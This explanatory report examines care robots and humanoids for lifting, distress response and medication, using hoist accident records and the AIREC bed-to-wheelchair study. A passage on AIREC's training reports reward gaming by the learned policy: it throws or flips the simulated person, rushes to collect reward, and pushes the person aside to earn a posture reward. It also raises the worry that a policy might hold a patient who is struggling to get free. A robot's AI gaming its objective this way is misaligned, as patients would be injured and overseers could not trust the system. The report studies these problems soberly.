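# Care humanoids that lift patients, respond to distress and manage medication: where a tool becomes an autonomous actor

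## What care robots do today and what they are asked to decide

Care robots are machines that help patients, frail older people, or the staff and relatives who look after them. A care humanoid is a care robot with a roughly human upper body and arms, on legs or wheels. Developers hope these humanoids will lift patients, respond to distress, and help with medication. By late 2026, most humanoids working in hospitals and care homes carried things, talked, led exercises, and gave reminders.

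Demand for care robots comes from ageing populations and a shortage of staff. People aged 65 and over made up 5% of the world's population in 1960 and 10% in 2024, according to United Nations figures cited in the review *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026). *Dolls, humanoids and artificial caregivers* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports an OECD average of five long-term-care workers per 100 people over 65, and states that industrialised countries would need over 60% more by 2040 to keep today's ratios.

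### The state of deployment in late 2026

Cui and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2025 and found 59 studies of humanoids with older people, covering 25 robots. The most common were Pepper, a wheeled humanoid with a tablet on its chest, and the much smaller Nao. Social interaction was a main function in 23 studies, cognitive training in 15 and physical activity in 11. Only one study dealt with emergency assistance and one with handing over objects. The reviewers contrast this narrow range with what older people need from carers, which includes help with feeding, toileting, bathing and changing position. Most of the trials were also small and short. Thirty-four of the 59 had 25 participants or fewer, and 30 of the 55 that gave a duration lasted a week or less. Such trials are better evidence of first impressions than of whether care improved.

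Reports from 2026 show newer hardware doing much the same work. Hospital robots are mainly porters, a job that doesn't require a human shape. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* describes machines that carry specimens, medications and equipment at a Florida hospital, and a new one that moves empty beds. Robots do similar work in care homes, where they carry laundry and meals, according to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Robot lahko dviguje tovor, ne more pa nadomestiti človeške topline*.

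The Chang Gung medical group in Taiwan has a transport robot that makes more than 200 trips a day in its operating theatres, and one humanoid that chats, dances and gives tours in a retirement village, according to 聯合新聞網's *跳舞、陪聊…人形機器人進駐長庚養生村*. Chang Gung would like the humanoid to remind residents about medicines and eventually to help move patients, but it cannot yet sense a patient's pain and adjust its force. Kropf (2025) writes in *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* that most care robots cannot independently dress a person or get them out of bed. Lifting by humanoids is still laboratory work, such as the bed-to-wheelchair transfer by the Japanese research robot AIREC.

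Private homes are harder still because every home differs. The robot maker Figure said in September 2026 that its humanoids completed 56% of trials of household tasks, such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 homes that were new to them. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* calls that rate insufficient for everyday chores, and none of the tasks involved touching a patient. A robot's appearance can also end a project before the robot does any work. The Korean newspaper 세계일보's *마주친 사람마다 기겁…中 병원에 설치된 인간형 로봇, 하루 만에 철거* reports that a large hospital in Nanjing removed a lifelike humanoid receptionist in November 2026 after complaints that it frightened people. Its head drooped when the power was off, and it stood facing the top of an escalator.

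In March 2026, a Unitree G1, a two-legged humanoid robot, spent three evenings in the first-floor lobby of the University of Tsukuba Hospital in Japan, after outpatient hours. ZEALS (2026), which supplied its software, says in a press release that the robot walked from the entrance to destinations such as the blood collection room, avoided traffic cones and pedestrians, gave directions by voice and carried items. The speakers lost power for a while, but the robot completed every planned test. The hospital's director said that the hospital would consider deployment within one to two years. The press release doesn't give the number of attempts or say how often a person stepped in. If the account is accurate, the robot found its own way through a quiet lobby, where no patient's treatment depended on the route.

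Shenzhen Nursing Home in China began using robots in 2019. When Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the home in August 2026, a humanoid was leading tai chi, another robot was playing Chinese chess with a resident, and a small walking robot called Wukong was listening to a woman's stories and replying with a few words of comfort. A wheeled humanoid delivered necessities, folded clothes and tidied tables. The home's vice president said the robots mattered most for psychological counselling and daily companionship. The article is favourable and gives no figures on staff time or mistakes. It also doesn't report whether Wukong passes anything on to the staff, which would matter if a resident told the robot about a fall or about wanting to die.

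Brian Marquis of Durham, New Hampshire, is 59 and has dementia and a traumatic brain injury. He and his wife Brenda live with a robot they call Robbie. It is a Stretch 4, a wheeled machine with a telescoping gripper and a screen for a face, and it sells for nearly $30,000. It is not a humanoid, but it does the work that developers plan for humanoids. The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* describes how Robbie rolls out several times a day, asks Brian whether he wants to exercise, and plays a workout video if he says yes. It also reminds him about meals and medicine, and prompts him about washing only after he has entered the bathroom.

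A laboratory at the University of New Hampshire runs the project and monitors the robot's technical condition remotely. *Systematic Co-Design of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Innovations for Healthy Aging* (Arthanat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its tests on the earlier Stretch 3, which lasted one to six months in the homes of five couples. Before the system starts, the household sets guidelines for the help it wants, and the system is given a map of the home and a stock of recorded messages. The software then operates the robot without a driver. It combines the time, the robot's position and readings from sensors around the home into a description of the current situation, for example that the person is in the living room, the robot is on its charger, no alarm is active and it is time for exercise. A planning program continuously checks this description and determines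 whether to trigger a service. A behaviour tree, which is a branching plan of steps, then carries out the service.

The researchers call this fully autonomous, which is fair within those limits. Yet Momotaz Begum, who leads the technical work, also called it "a research prototype maintained by graduate students", as Sanborn (2025) reports in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*. By September 2026, the University of New Hampshire's *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Helping Participants Stay Independent at Home* (2026) stated that the system needed no daily maintenance. Early in the study, the robot got stuck on rugs and failed to dock, and some caregivers felt they had to "baby-sit" it. They came to trust it for selected tasks or limited periods. Brenda Marquis now goes out for groceries while Robbie stays with Brian, but one caregiver in the study did not expect to leave a spouse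 with the robot for three days. The couples volunteered out of an interest in robotics, so other families may well be less patient.

### Three kinds of care and four decisions

Lifting, distress response and medication make different demands on a machine. In lifting, the robot bears part or all of a person's weight. Distress response begins with noticing a sign such as a fall, a shout or an attempt to climb out of bed, and ends with help arriving or a judgement that help isn't needed. Medication tasks range from giving a spoken reminder to handing over tablets to changing a dose.

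Lifting patients, responding to distress and managing medication each involve four decisions: whether to start an action, how to carry it out, when to stop, and whom to tell. The last decision concerns the overseer, meaning the nurse, carer or relative whom the robot can alert. A robot "decides" when its software selects one course of action over another and no person makes that choice at the time.

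| | Whether to start | How to carry it out | When to stop | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lifting** | Is the patient awake and ready to move? | Where to place the arms and how fast to rise | Halt if the patient cries out or slips | Call a nurse if the transfer fails halfway |
| **Distress response** | Is a shout at night a call for help or a dream? | Speak from the doorway or go to the bed | Accept "I'm fine" and end the check, or ask again | Wake the daughter, page the night nurse or call an ambulance |
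| **Medication** | Remind at eight o'clock or wait until the patient wakes | Speak, show a picture of the tablet or hand over the box | Give up after the third unanswered reminder | Report the missed dose to the carer |

Care tasks differ in how long a person has to correct a robot's mistake. A robot can repeat an ignored reminder ten minutes later, but a patient suspended halfway between bed and chair cannot wait that long. Some designers take this difference into account. *MEMOR-E* (2026) describes a mobile robot for people with Alzheimer's disease that offers only non-invasive, reversible help through a tablet. The robot does not handle objects or dispense medicine.

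People can also settle a decision in advance and leave the machine to detect when the rule applies. *UNH Awarded $2.8 Million to Develop Robots to Care for People* (University of New Hampshire, 2021) describes the New Hampshire team's original plan for missed medicines. If a sensor beside the pill bottle registered that nobody had moved it, the robot would remind the patient aloud, and after a few failed attempts it would alert a caregiver elsewhere. The designers had chosen when to start, when to give up and whom to tell. The robot only had to establish whether the patient had taken the medicine, which proved difficult because a bottle can move without anyone swallowing a tablet. One caregiver in the home study asked how the robot determined that a dose had been taken. Arthanat and colleagues responded with software that recognises activities on camera and a checklist that the patient or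 caregiver fills in.

Based on the four decisions, this report provisionally calls a device a tool if a person makes every consequential decision at the time of use, and an autonomous actor if the device makes at least some of those decisions itself. Calling a device an autonomous actor does not imply that it is conscious or morally responsible, and theories of agency differ on what more a real agent would need. A robot applying rules that a family wrote days earlier fits neither definition comfortably.

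### Remote, supervised and autonomous operation

In remote operation, a person elsewhere controls the robot's movements or choices. In supervised operation, the robot performs the task itself, but a person starts it, monitors it or stands ready to step in. In autonomous operation, the robot makes decisions without a person controlling or approving them at the time. Cui and colleagues found that current humanoids mostly work under supervision, executing set tasks but relying on people to start them, keep them safe and interpret the situation.

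A film or published study can easily give the wrong impression of whether a robot is acting on its own or under human control. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), a paper on medication robots, reports that an earlier robot, which helped people with dementia as needed, depended on a human operator to judge the need. Other researchers remotely controlled the robot Pepper while it helped people with dementia through set tasks. Such experiments show how patients react to a robot's help, but they are not evidence that a robot can work out by itself when to help.

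A robot can operate in different modes for different decisions at the same time. Alter-Ego, a 1.2-metre robot, began a trial in April 2026 in a Milan hospital unit for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that progressively destroys the nerves controlling movement. It can stand in for a doctor who is working remotely, fetch a bottle of water or guide a patient to treatment, according to Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026). In June an operator still controlled it from a distance, and it was due to work autonomously from July, as InternetUA's *В італійській лікарні тестують 1,2-метрового робота для допомоги пацієнтам* (2026) reports. But when a patient entered a pain score on the robot's chest screen, a fixed rule already determined whom to tell, and the score went to the ward's nurses at once. One neurologist stressed that nobody had considered letting the robot give patients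 their tablets.

The New Hampshire project also mixes modes of control. In the homes, the software starts a reminder and steers the robot to the person. The words come from a recording or, in later versions, from a language model under restrictions, and the household can pause the machine. Fetching worked differently, at least in public. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) includes a photograph from April 2026 of a robot bringing someone a drink at the university while an engineer behind it operates it. Commercial home humanoids may settle into a similar mixture. 1X says that its NEO will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely for harder tasks. In such a household, whether the robot is autonomous would depend on the task, and the answer could change within an afternoon.

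### The robot's autonomy and the patient's autonomy

Engineers use "autonomy" to mean a robot's capacity to operate without a person controlling it at the time, while nurses use it to mean a patient's ability to live by their own wishes and values, which includes turning help down. Kropf argues that for people with dementia this ability is relational, meaning that relatives and friends who know what someone has always cared about can help uphold those wishes when the person can no longer state them. On that view, a patient may need a great deal of help and still be autonomous.

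A more autonomous robot can make a patient more independent. One man in the New Hampshire study learned to make coffee without help three or four days a week by following a video on the robot's screen, and Brian Marquis said the washing prompts "set me free".

People can also come to dislike a reminder they requested. Sanborn describes a participant who asked for a daily reminder to wear the right shoes for walks and later found it intrusive, because he already knew he could manage. In another study, Arthanat and colleagues gave one household's reminder about dressing properly for walks the top score on their scale, because the patient now did so every time without the caregiver's prompting. That scale measures whether the patient reached the goal, so a patient who reached it but had come to resent the reminder would get the same score.

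A harder case is the couple for whom the team set up a bed alarm. The patient had severe dementia and was at high risk of falling when standing up. When a camera system detected an attempt to leave the bed, the robot, waiting near the bedroom, warned the patient not to stand and alerted the caregiver. The researchers counted two occasions on which the patient tried to get out of bed and the system stopped them. It may have prevented a fall each time.

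## Lifting a patient: the hoist and the AIREC humanoid

Carers usually use a powered hoist to move a patient who cannot get out of bed unaided. The carer fits a fabric sling around the patient, hooks it to a bar and presses a button. A motor raises the bar, lifting the patient in the sling, and the carer guides them over a chair or wheelchair. Some hoists stand on wheels and others run along a ceiling track. A passive hoist takes the whole weight of a patient who can do little to help, while a standing hoist supports one who can still bear some weight on their feet.

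The motor lifts the patient, but people make all four decisions, so the hoist is a plain tool. It is also a good standard for judging a lifting robot, because lifting equipment became routine in British care after the manual handling regulations of 1992, and there is a long record of what carers have to notice and what happens when they miss it.

### What carers check before a lift

Clinical Skills Limited's *Transferring People with Hoists* (2019), a training sheet for care staff, lists sixteen questions to ask before hoisting anyone. Most concern the equipment, such as whether the battery has enough charge, whether the sling is compatible with the hoist, and whether the carer can work the emergency lowering device. The patient's weight must also be within the safe working loads of both the hoist and the sling, so Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust's *Using Hoists to Move Patients Policy*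 (2024) requires staff to record it in the care plan.

Sling size matters as much as strength. A patient can slide through the gap beneath the buttocks if the sling is too large, or fall out if it is too small. *Moving and handling equipment* (2026), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, says the care plan should name the hoist, the type and size of sling, the loops to use and the number of carers. So someone who knows the patient has already made many of the choices before the carer arrives.

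The carer still has to judge whether the plan fits the patient that day. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Patient Lifts Safety Guide* tells carers to check that an alert patient can follow instructions and is ready to be lifted, and to avoid using a lift if the patient is agitated, resistant or combative. With a standing hoist, if the carer has any doubt that the patient can cooperate, they must stop, make the patient safe and ask a manager.

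Pain needs attention well before the move. According to *Safe Patient Handling*, a nursing skills page from North Dakota State University, the nurse should score the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and offer a prescribed painkiller 30 to 60 minutes beforehand.

Tubes and lines add another hazard. Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust warns carers to watch the position of the patient's head near the bar, especially if the patient has a feeding tube through the nose or a Hickman catheter, which runs into a large vein in the chest. In Manitoba, Canada, Shared Health's *SWP-SPH-Floor Lift Transfer* instructs staff to move any attached pump or tube along with the patient. If a pump is left beside the bed, the line could be pulled out as the patient is moved to a chair.

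The Leicestershire rules also require staff to explain what they are doing and obtain consent before any care begins, including moving a patient. Consent must be voluntary and informed, and the patient must have capacity, meaning the legal ability to make that particular decision. Patients who understand what is about to happen can consent without words, as in the trust's example of someone holding out an arm to have their pulse taken. In a hoist transfer, the equivalent might be a patient leaning forward so that the carer can slip the sling behind their back. A carer who knows the patient can usually tell this movement from a flinch, and the hoist plays no part in that judgement.

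### Who watches during the lift

The check continues once the motor starts. The FDA guide tells carers to raise the patient two inches, then look at the straps, ask whether the patient is comfortable and watch for unspoken signs of discomfort. NHSScotland Assure's *Hoist spreader bar and looped sling attachments* (2024) calls for a similar pause as the straps tighten. Scottish staff had reported several near misses in which a sling loop came off its hook, sometimes because new loop material was stiff. If the lift cannot go on safely, the notice tells staff to return the patient to a position of safety as well as stop the lift.

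The Leicestershire trust requires at least two carers for a mobile hoist because it considers this safe practice, though it acknowledges that no professional body or manufacturer demands it. One carer may struggle to work the hoist while watching the patient's head and feet, and a patient can swing if nobody steadies them, which may tip the hoist over. A carer may use a mobile hoist alone only if an individual assessment shows no added risk. Ceiling hoists and standing hoists sometimes need only one carer.

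Other bodies give slightly different advice on how many carers a lift needs. Under the FDA guide, most lifts need two or more. Shared Health sets a minimum of two for its floor lifts and suggests more for patients who are very tall or obese, have had recent surgery or a fracture, or behave in ways that interfere with care. HSE leaves the number to a risk assessment and notes that some people can safely use a hoist at home without help. If the assessment shows that two carers are needed, one operates the hoist while the other keeps the patient in a safe position, maintains their cooperation and reassures them.

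The second carer is there largely to watch the patient and talk to them, so a robot that replaces the hoist's motor and the carer's arms would replace only part of the team.

### What the accident records show

In October 2015, NHS England issued a safety alert about falls from hoists. Its search of incident reports from 2011 to 2014 had found 15 falls that caused harm, including one death and three severe injuries. The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), held 78 reports of similar incidents from the same years, including three deaths and nine severe injuries. Some incidents may appear in both sets. The common causes were too few carers, poor assessment of the patient, a sling of the wrong type or size, straps fitted wrongly, and confusion over who maintained the equipment. In one case, a staff member hoisted a patient alone, and the patient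 fell out of the sling, broke both ankles and later died.

An earlier HSE analysis had similar findings. Lincolnshire County Council's *Reducing Hoist Accidents* (2012) reports that 99 of the 163 incidents HSE examined were falls, and that slings of the wrong size contributed most. Slings that were too large accounted for the biggest group.

Equipment fails too. The MHRA's *Freedom of Information request on hoisting incidents (FOI 21/951)* (2022) gives yearly totals that add up to 643 reported incidents with hoists and slings between 2014 and August 2021, 20 of which involved a death. The causes it lists include electrical and mechanical failure, poor instructions, bad maintenance and mistakes in use. A later reply, *FOI 24/059* (2024), counts six reports involving a death from 2021 to 2023. Investigators had linked one to installation and use and another to maintenance and use, but the MHRA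 had no established cause for the other four.

None of these figures is an accident rate. The MHRA cautions that nobody knows how many people use the devices, that many reports are voluntary, and that a report doesn't prove the device caused the harm. Death registrations can't provide a rate either, because the coding system has no category for hoists, as the UK statistics office ONS explained in 2021 in reply to a similar request. A company that wants to show its robot is safer than a hoist will have to run the comparison itself. The records do show that many patients were harmed because someone misjudged the patient or fitted the sling badly, which a stronger or smoother motor would not have prevented.

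### Robots that lift with a carer's help

Some robotic lifts leave control to staff, as a hoist does. The Danish company PTR Robots developed a mobile lift with a university hospital and a nursing home. It can move patients between bed, wheelchair and toilet, raise them after a fall, and take part of their weight while they practise walking. It also folds to fit through an ordinary doorway. The Robot Report describes caregivers using it to handle transfers, which suggests that it is a more flexible hoist under staff control, although the article doesn't specify who steers.

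Humanoids that lift people in their arms predate the current enthusiasm for humanoids. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) dates this work to 2006–2015 and reports that RI-MAN, RIBA and TWENDY-ONE, all built in Japan, were the first humanoids shown moving people from bed to chair. RIBA had a rounded bear's face, which its makers at the research institute RIKEN hoped would put patients at ease. RIKEN's last robot in the series, ROBEAR, appeared in 2015.

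These machines followed a predefined movement while a caregiver did key steps, such as lifting the patient's legs, and made small adjustments for the patient's height. ifeng's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), a Chinese news feature, states that RIBA-II lifted a patient "independently" in 2011. Both accounts could be true if the robot bore the weight by itself while a person prepared the patient and corrected the position.

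ifeng also mentions two series of Chinese care humanoids, Tianshu and Tianji, whose maker lists transfers among their functions, along with bathing and feeding. The feature gives no weights, trial results or account of what staff do during a lift, so it is hard to say how far these machines have got.

### How AIREC learned to lift

AIREC (AI-driven Robot for Embrace and Care) is a wheeled humanoid at Waseda University in Tokyo. In November 2026, it drew attention for moving a medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without human help during the movement. Miller and colleagues believe this was the first such transfer by a humanoid.

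The robot has 35 degrees of freedom, or independent directions of movement, with 14 in the arms, 12 in the hands, and three each in the head, torso and wheeled base. The simulated patient adds another 15 joints. A programmer would find it hard to specify by hand how all of these should move while the robot squeezes its arms between a body and a mattress, lifts, turns, and lowers the body between two armrests.

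The team instead used reinforcement learning, training by trial and error against a numerical reward. They ran 2,048 copies of the scene at once in a physics simulation. Thirty times a second, the program received the positions, speeds and forces of the joints and the location of five points on the simulated body, and produced a small change for every joint. An attempt ended early if the robot tipped too far or dropped the person. Training produces a policy, the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into movements. A competitive policy for moving the simulated person took about an hour to train on a single graphics card.

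Trial and error alone tends to fail on a task this long, because random movements almost never lift a person, let alone seat one. So the researchers gave the program three aids.

They began by pairing points on the robot with points on the body. Eight points mark the robot's base, chest, arms and hands, and five mark the person's shoulders, thighs and waist. The hands belong with the left shoulder and left thigh, and the arms with the right shoulder and right thigh. The program receives the distance between each pair and earns more reward as the distances shrink. The score for a pair is

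1 − tanh(distance / k)

which is close to 1 when the points nearly touch and falls towards 0 as they separate; k sets how quickly it falls. The reward thus favours using both whole arms, where a simpler reward would have cared only about the hands. The team chose the pairs to make the transfer more comfortable.

The next aid governs the reward for transport. Moving the person towards the wheelchair counts only while the robot stays close to them. The researchers multiply the transport reward by a gate:

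σ = 1 / (1 + e^((d − d₀)/k))

d is the largest distance among the paired points on the hands and forearms, d₀ is a threshold of 30 cm, and k sets how sharply the gate closes. When d is far below 30 cm, σ is near 1 and the robot gets almost the full transport reward. It gets half at 30 cm and about 5% when d exceeds the threshold by 3k. Because d is the largest gap, the robot can't keep the gate open by holding on with one hand while the other arm hangs free. The gate measures only closeness, not contact or pressure.

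Finally, the researchers drew a suggested path for the body, a smooth curve of 100 waypoints from bed to wheelchair. Rewarding the robot only for getting nearer to the chair pulls it along the straightest line, which may run into an obstacle, so the curve leads around it. Early in training, the simulated body followed the whole curve. It later left the curve as the policy found better routes to the chair.

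### Thrown, flipped and carried by the ankles

To find out whether the aids mattered, the team trained a baseline without them. It received the joint positions and the distances from the two hands to the body, and its transport reward depended on the body's remaining distance from the chair. The team trained it five times in each setting, from a different random start each time.

With the wheelchair close to the bed, the baseline typically threw the simulated person, dropped them into its other hand, or lifted them by the head or a single thigh. With the wheelchair farther away and an obstacle in between, only one of its five runs succeeded. In one of the others the robot carried the person upside down by the ankles, in two it launched them into the air, overhead and behind itself, and in the fourth it flipped them through a full circle. With all three aids, the robot carried the person in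 much the same way in every run in both settings.

The baseline's reward specified where the body should end up but almost nothing about how it should get there. The learning program had only that number to guide it, so the result was not a fault in the ordinary sense. A nurse who asks a colleague to get Mr Jones into his chair doesn't have to add that he mustn't be thrown, because the colleague knows what the request is for.

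Comparing all the aids with none can't show which one prevented the throwing, but a simpler experiment with a large ball separates their effects better. With the paired points, the robot learned to encircle the ball with both arms but still threw it. With the gate added, it carried the ball but got stuck against the side of the target box. Adding the suggested path got it up and over the edge.

Even with the aids in place, the team kept finding that the reward didn't match what they intended. When they rewarded accurate placement at every moment, the program rushed to the chair to collect the reward for longer and placed the body less precisely. They switched to rewarding the change in accuracy from one moment to the next. Those changes add up to the final accuracy minus the starting accuracy, so arriving early no longer earns extra reward. They also had to give the reward for returning to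 a resting posture only when the person was in the chair, since the robot could otherwise earn it by pushing the person aside on the way back. Because the simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, some policies pressed hard against it to help with the placement, which would have tipped over a real one.

In each of these cases the researchers noticed the problem and corrected it, but other problems that matter to a patient would be harder to notice. The published reward has no term for pain, pressure on fragile skin or a hospital gown riding up. The simulated body has no catheter, so a transfer that would pull out a real patient's catheter would earn the same reward as one that wouldn't, and nobody watching the simulation would see anything wrong.

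### The test on a mannequin

For the physical test, the researchers put AIREC in a replica bedroom with an adjustable hospital bed and a standard Japanese wheelchair. The patient was a plastic medical mannequin in jeans and a jumper, 155 cm tall and weighing 15 kg, about as much as a child of three or four. They loosely wrapped its wrists together and its knees together to simplify the task. They tried the wheelchair in two positions, one facing the head of the bed and the other at the foot of the bed, facing away.

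The team recorded movements that the learned policy had produced in simulation and replayed them open-loop on the robot, so AIREC made the same movements whatever the mannequin did. The team slowed the replay to a third of the training speed because the real motors responded differently from the simulated ones at higher speeds. The bed, the wheelchair and the mannequin had to be in the same positions as in the simulation.

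AIREC lifted the mannequin, carried it to the wheelchair, put it down and withdrew its arms. The same recording did not always produce the same result, though, and some attempts failed. Miller and colleagues do not report how many attempts succeeded or failed, and they state that the demonstration does not fully validate the policy on hardware. The demonstration is evidence that a real robot can perform the movement found in simulation.

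The more impressive figures all come from the simulation, and it is easy to attach them to the robot by mistake.

| | In simulation | On the physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Body** | Jointed model of a person, 11–33 kg | Mannequin, 15 kg |
| **Height** | 155 cm in the main tests, 115–180 cm in a separate one | 155 cm |
| **Control** | Closed-loop, with a new command 30 times a second | Open-loop replay at a third of the speed |
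| **Disturbance** | Random pushes of 300–500 N in some training runs | None applied |
| **Result** | The same way of carrying in all five training runs | Successful transfers and some failures, not counted |

The simulation also had problems at both ends of the height range. At 115 cm, the simulated person's feet started out resting on the robot's hand, and near 180 cm the narrow wheelchair was a tight fit. The policy completed the transfer in most cases, which is promising for a simulation but would be a poor result on a ward.

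The phrase "no human intervention" therefore needs qualification. Nobody touched AIREC during the transfer, but the robot also could not change its plan. People decided when to start, and software had planned the movement some time earlier for a different body. During the run, the only decision left was whether to stop, and fixed limits on balance, joint position and motor force determined that. AIREC needed less help than RIBA, but it was carrying something that could not be hurt, while RIBA's caregivers watched a living patient and made corrections.

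### Why AIREC cannot yet lift an adult

Strength is the simpler obstacle. A shoulder motor must supply torque, a turning force that grows with the weight and its distance from the joint. Miller and colleagues calculate that each shoulder needs about 375 newton-metres (Nm) to hold a 50 kg person half a metre in front of the robot, while AIREC's motors are rated for 220 Nm.

Their sum adds the robot's 25 kg arm to the 50 kg person and multiplies by gravity and by half a metre:

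(50 + 25) kg × 10 m/s² × 0.5 m = 375 Nm

This puts the whole person on each shoulder, as if each arm were lifting alone. If the two arms share the load evenly, each carries 25 kg of the patient, and the requirement falls:

(25 + 25) kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.5 m ≈ 245 Nm

That is still more than the motors can supply, but by 25 Nm rather than 155 Nm. The shared figure also fits better with the payload of about 35 kg that the team reports elsewhere. If the load is split evenly, 220 Nm would hold roughly 40 kg, a small margin above that payload. If each shoulder had to bear the full weight, the limit would be about 20 kg.

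Both calculations assume that the robot is holding a person still. Lifting them, turning with them or catching a slip takes more force, and many patients weigh far more than 50 kg. Stronger motors exist, so the researchers regard this as an engineering problem. They consider safety the deeper problem, because nothing guarantees that a typical neural network won't produce a dangerous movement in a slightly different situation.

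### Stopping with a person in the air

Most machines have an emergency stop because a machine that isn't moving is usually harmless. A lift is different while someone hangs from it.

Shirley Ashelford, a 60-year-old with multiple sclerosis, used a ceiling hoist at her London home to move from her bed to a mobility scooter. She mostly operated it herself to stay independent. On 20 July 2021, the hoist failed to lower her, leaving her suspended with her feet about two inches from the floor. Her chest harness was designed to tighten under load so that she couldn't slip through. In *Shirley Ashelford*, the coroner Williams (2023) found that the harness kept tightening and that, with her breathing already weakened by her illness, she died of asphyxia.

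The hoist had an emergency cord for lowering. Her husband, who found her, had never been trained to use it, and he cut her down with a knife and scissors from the kitchen. In March, she had written to her occupational therapist about being trapped for five minutes. In April, a contractor advised the council to replace the hoist, but the advice went to a different department. Three weeks before her death, an inspector who knew of neither warning reported no dangerous defects.

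The FDA's hoist guide says never to leave a patient unattended in a lift or suspended for more than a few minutes, and to lower them by hand with the emergency release if the power fails. Patients can be injured even when staff are present. NELP, a US employment-rights organisation, reproduces a 2018 report to the FDA in which a lift stuck during a transfer from bed to wheelchair and allegedly began to tilt. The staff got the resident down to the floor, but she was injured.

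AIREC stops itself in two situations, one of which is when a motor or joint exceeds its rated limits. Miller and colleagues report that this happened often while the robot was lowering the mannequin into the wheelchair, when the weight and the precision required pushed several joints close to their limits. They could not solve the problem directly. A halt at that point with a mannequin means trying again, but it would leave a patient in the robot's arms just above the seat, perhaps bent forward, with the robot unable to put them down.

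The other trigger is balance. The robot's software tracks its zero-moment point, roughly the spot on the floor where its weight and its momentum together press down. In one direction, the position is

p = x − z·a / (v + g)

where x is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, z its height, a its horizontal acceleration, v its vertical acceleration and g gravity. If the point leaves a square 12 cm across, AIREC halts. The square is small. For a robot with its centre of mass 80 cm above the floor (an illustrative figure), a horizontal acceleration of about 0.75 m/s² is enough to move the point from the middle to the edge. A patient who lunged for the bedrail could plausibly do that. Reaching down to a low wheelchair seat already forced the team to trade a secure grip against balance. A humanoid that falls while carrying someone may also land on them, which is a worse accident than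 a fall from a sling.

A care humanoid therefore cannot treat halting as its safe state. This is an inference from the hoist cases and AIREC's design, and Miller and colleagues do not put it in those terms. A robot holding a person would need a way to lower them after a fault, and someone nearby would have to know how to use it. If the joints lock in a power cut, the patient stays where they are, possibly under pressure, and if the joints go slack, the patient falls. A slow, controlled descent seems best, but it is only safe if there is something underneath to support the patient, and halfway between bed and chair there is only the floor.

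A remote operator may not be able to rescue the patient either. The AIREC team had an expert try to lift a mannequin by moving a detailed puppet of the robot, whose movements the robot copied. The mannequin kept slipping under its own weight faster than the operator could react. This was only one set-up, and better controls or a sense of touch might help, but the result suggests that the machine will have to make the split-second corrections in a lift, even where a person still decides whether to start or stop it.

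### When the patient struggles

Real patients have spasms and tremors, so the researchers also trained policies in simulation while pushing the person's chest at random moments with a force of 300 to 500 newtons, comparable to the weight of 30 to 50 kg. The robot learned to wrap its left hand over the left shoulder, bring its right hand closer to the chest, and draw the body in towards its torso. The reward did not specify this tighter hold, but the policy learned it because the robot lost hold of the person more often with a looser one.

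That is a good response to a spasm. But a patient may also push because something hurts, because they are frightened, or because they have changed their mind and want to be put down. The policy can't distinguish between these cases because its inputs are joint readings, forces and the positions of points on the body, not the patient's voice or face. A policy that learned to hold on against random pushes might do the same to a patient who is trying to get free. Miller and colleagues do not raise this possibility, and nobody has tested it. The simulation recorded where the arms went but not how hard they squeezed, so a closer hold is not necessarily painful.

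Letting go of a struggling patient would make them fall. A carer with a hoist can stop, ask what is wrong, lower the patient back onto the bed and wait. This keeps the patient safe and respects that they may withdraw consent during the move. To do the same, a robot would have to tell a struggle from a spasm, or at least treat every struggle as a possible refusal and return the patient to the nearest safe surface. AIREC's training did not reward going back, because the wheelchair was the only rewarded destination. A robot that keeps hold of someone who wants to be released may also be restraining them, and restraint is subject to its own rules.

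A related problem is how hard the robot presses. Miller and colleagues consider whole-body touch sensing essential for future versions, and they suggest control methods that limit the force the arms can apply. Neither idea is new, and RI-MAN's developers published a description of its touch sensors in 2008. The limit must still allow enough force to hold a heavy adult, but the skin of a frail 85-year-old may not tolerate that much. The limit would therefore have to be set for each patient, just as a sling has to be chosen for each patient.

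### The case for a humanoid

A better hoist therefore looks like an easier way to spare nurses' backs than a humanoid. Miller and colleagues take this objection seriously and present the humanoid as one option alongside specialised devices. Their main argument is that it could be more economical, because a single mobile machine could share its sensors and software across many care tasks and developers wouldn't have to start again for each one. It could also travel where a hoist can't, such as over rough ground or, one day, onto an aircraft. They add that a robot need not copy a human carer's technique, which has to protect the carer's spine.

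The argument about sharing is reasonable but depends on tasks AIREC has not yet learned. A hospital that bought a humanoid today only to lift patients would get less from it than from a hoist. Convenience is perhaps a more practical argument for the humanoid. *Barriers and Facilitators for the Use of Patient Lifts by Healthcare Workers*, a review of 57 studies, found that staff often don't use lifts because they are short of time, or because the lift is unavailable or inconveniently stored. A robot that came to the bedside by itself would remove some of these obstacles, if the hospital had enough of them and the transfer didn't take too long.

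The researchers also argue that lifting robots could make people more independent, because those who need a carer for every transfer can get up only when a carer is free. Miller and colleagues quote Henry Evans, who became mute and quadriplegic after a stroke, calling robots "the best hope for significant independence" for severely disabled people. Shirley Ashelford also wanted independence, and for years her hoist gave it to her. A humanoid that lifted people who live alone would have to do better than her hoist when the machine stops with the person off the ground and nobody else awake.

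## Responding to distress: robots that decide whether to call for help

Unlike a hoist, some companion robots for older people who live alone can send a message when something is wrong. ElliQ, a tabletop robot sold in the United States, can notify a caregiver when its user feels unwell, and Hyodol, a South Korean doll, can alert relatives and welfare workers. Neither is a care humanoid, and they cannot lift or hold anyone. A humanoid that finds a resident on the floor at night will also have to decide whom to tell, and its arms will give it more ways to help or harm the resident.

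### What sets off an alert

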